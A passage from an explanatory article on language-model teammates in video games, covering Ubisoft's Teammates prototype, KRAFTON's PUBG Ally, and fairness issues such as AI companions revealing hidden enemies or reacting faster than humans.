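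The player can also talk to an assistant called Jaspar. Wccftech's *Ubisoft Reveals ‘Teammates’ Playable GenAI Experience* says that Jaspar can point out threats, remind players of their objectives and suggest what to do next. It can also open menus and change settings, which gives the agent some control over both how the player sees the game and what happens in it. This might greatly help a player who can't easily use a menu, but she would need an equally easy way to undo a change she hadn't meant to request.

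Hypebeast's *Ubisoft Debuts Prototype Game With Voice-Controlled AI Teammates* (2025) reports that the prototype combines Google's Gemini model with Ubisoft's software and game engine. Gemini usually runs in data centres, so Teammates may have the network delay that KRAFTON wanted to avoid. But a large model can handle a wider range of language than one that fits on a player's graphics card.

Ubisoft's team didn't want the model to take over the storytelling. One member told Wccftech that the team's role was to give the AI meaning, "ensuring logic doesn't replace soul". In a single mission, the writers can give Pablo and Sofia fixed personalities and prepare for many things players are likely to ask. This would be much harder in a battle royale, where every match unfolds differently.

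A few hundred people tried Teammates in a closed playtest, but Luo and colleagues point out that Ubisoft reported no controlled study of the results. Teammates therefore shows that such squadmates are possible, but not how often they misunderstand orders or whether they improve the game.

A character that can talk with players may not follow their tactical orders. In 2025, Fortnite let squads recruit Darth Vader and speak with him through a language model. Luo and colleagues note that the official description covers the conversation but doesn't establish that the model controlled his tactics.

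### Fairness against other players

In the Ally Duo beta, players competed against other teams of one person and one AI, according to TechRadar, so everyone had the same kind of teammate. KRAFTON offered the mode separately, in the game's Arcade section, so people who didn't want to face AI teammates could avoid it.

The same teammate may still help some players more than others. Ally works in English, Korean and Chinese, and only on computers with a suitable graphics card. If its speech recognition has trouble with a player's accent or speech impairment, Ally will follow fewer of that player's orders. Letting players type orders or press buttons instead would reduce this disadvantage.

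KRAFTON says Ally doesn't learn by itself during play, so one player can't train a stronger model than another. Its memory can still differ between players, but remembering details such as a player's favourite rifle gives only a small advantage.

A bigger concern is that Ella could give players information they shouldn't have. Online shooters commonly ban programs that reveal hidden enemies. Ella's observation tools get their information from the game engine, which tracks every player's position. If a tool reported an enemy that nobody in Ella's position could see, an order like "tell me where they are" would work like one of these banned programs. The enemy that Ella marked through trees at 200 metres may have been visible through a gap, but opponents might suspect otherwise. A fair tool would report only what a human teammate could see or hear from the same place.

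The behaviour tree needs similar limits, because software can aim faster and more accurately than people. Researchers testing agents in Honor of Kings slowed the agents' reactions to match those of skilled players. A shooter game could also add human-like errors to its agents' aim.

Rules are harder to write for matches where only some players have AI help. Several people interviewed about game copilots worried that opponents would call it cheating. A publisher could allow software that presses buttons for players who can't, and ban software that gives players information they wouldn't otherwise have. But the Rocket League copilot did both when it jumped for balls the player couldn't see. Restricting what the copilot can see would remove that advantage but keep the help with the controls.
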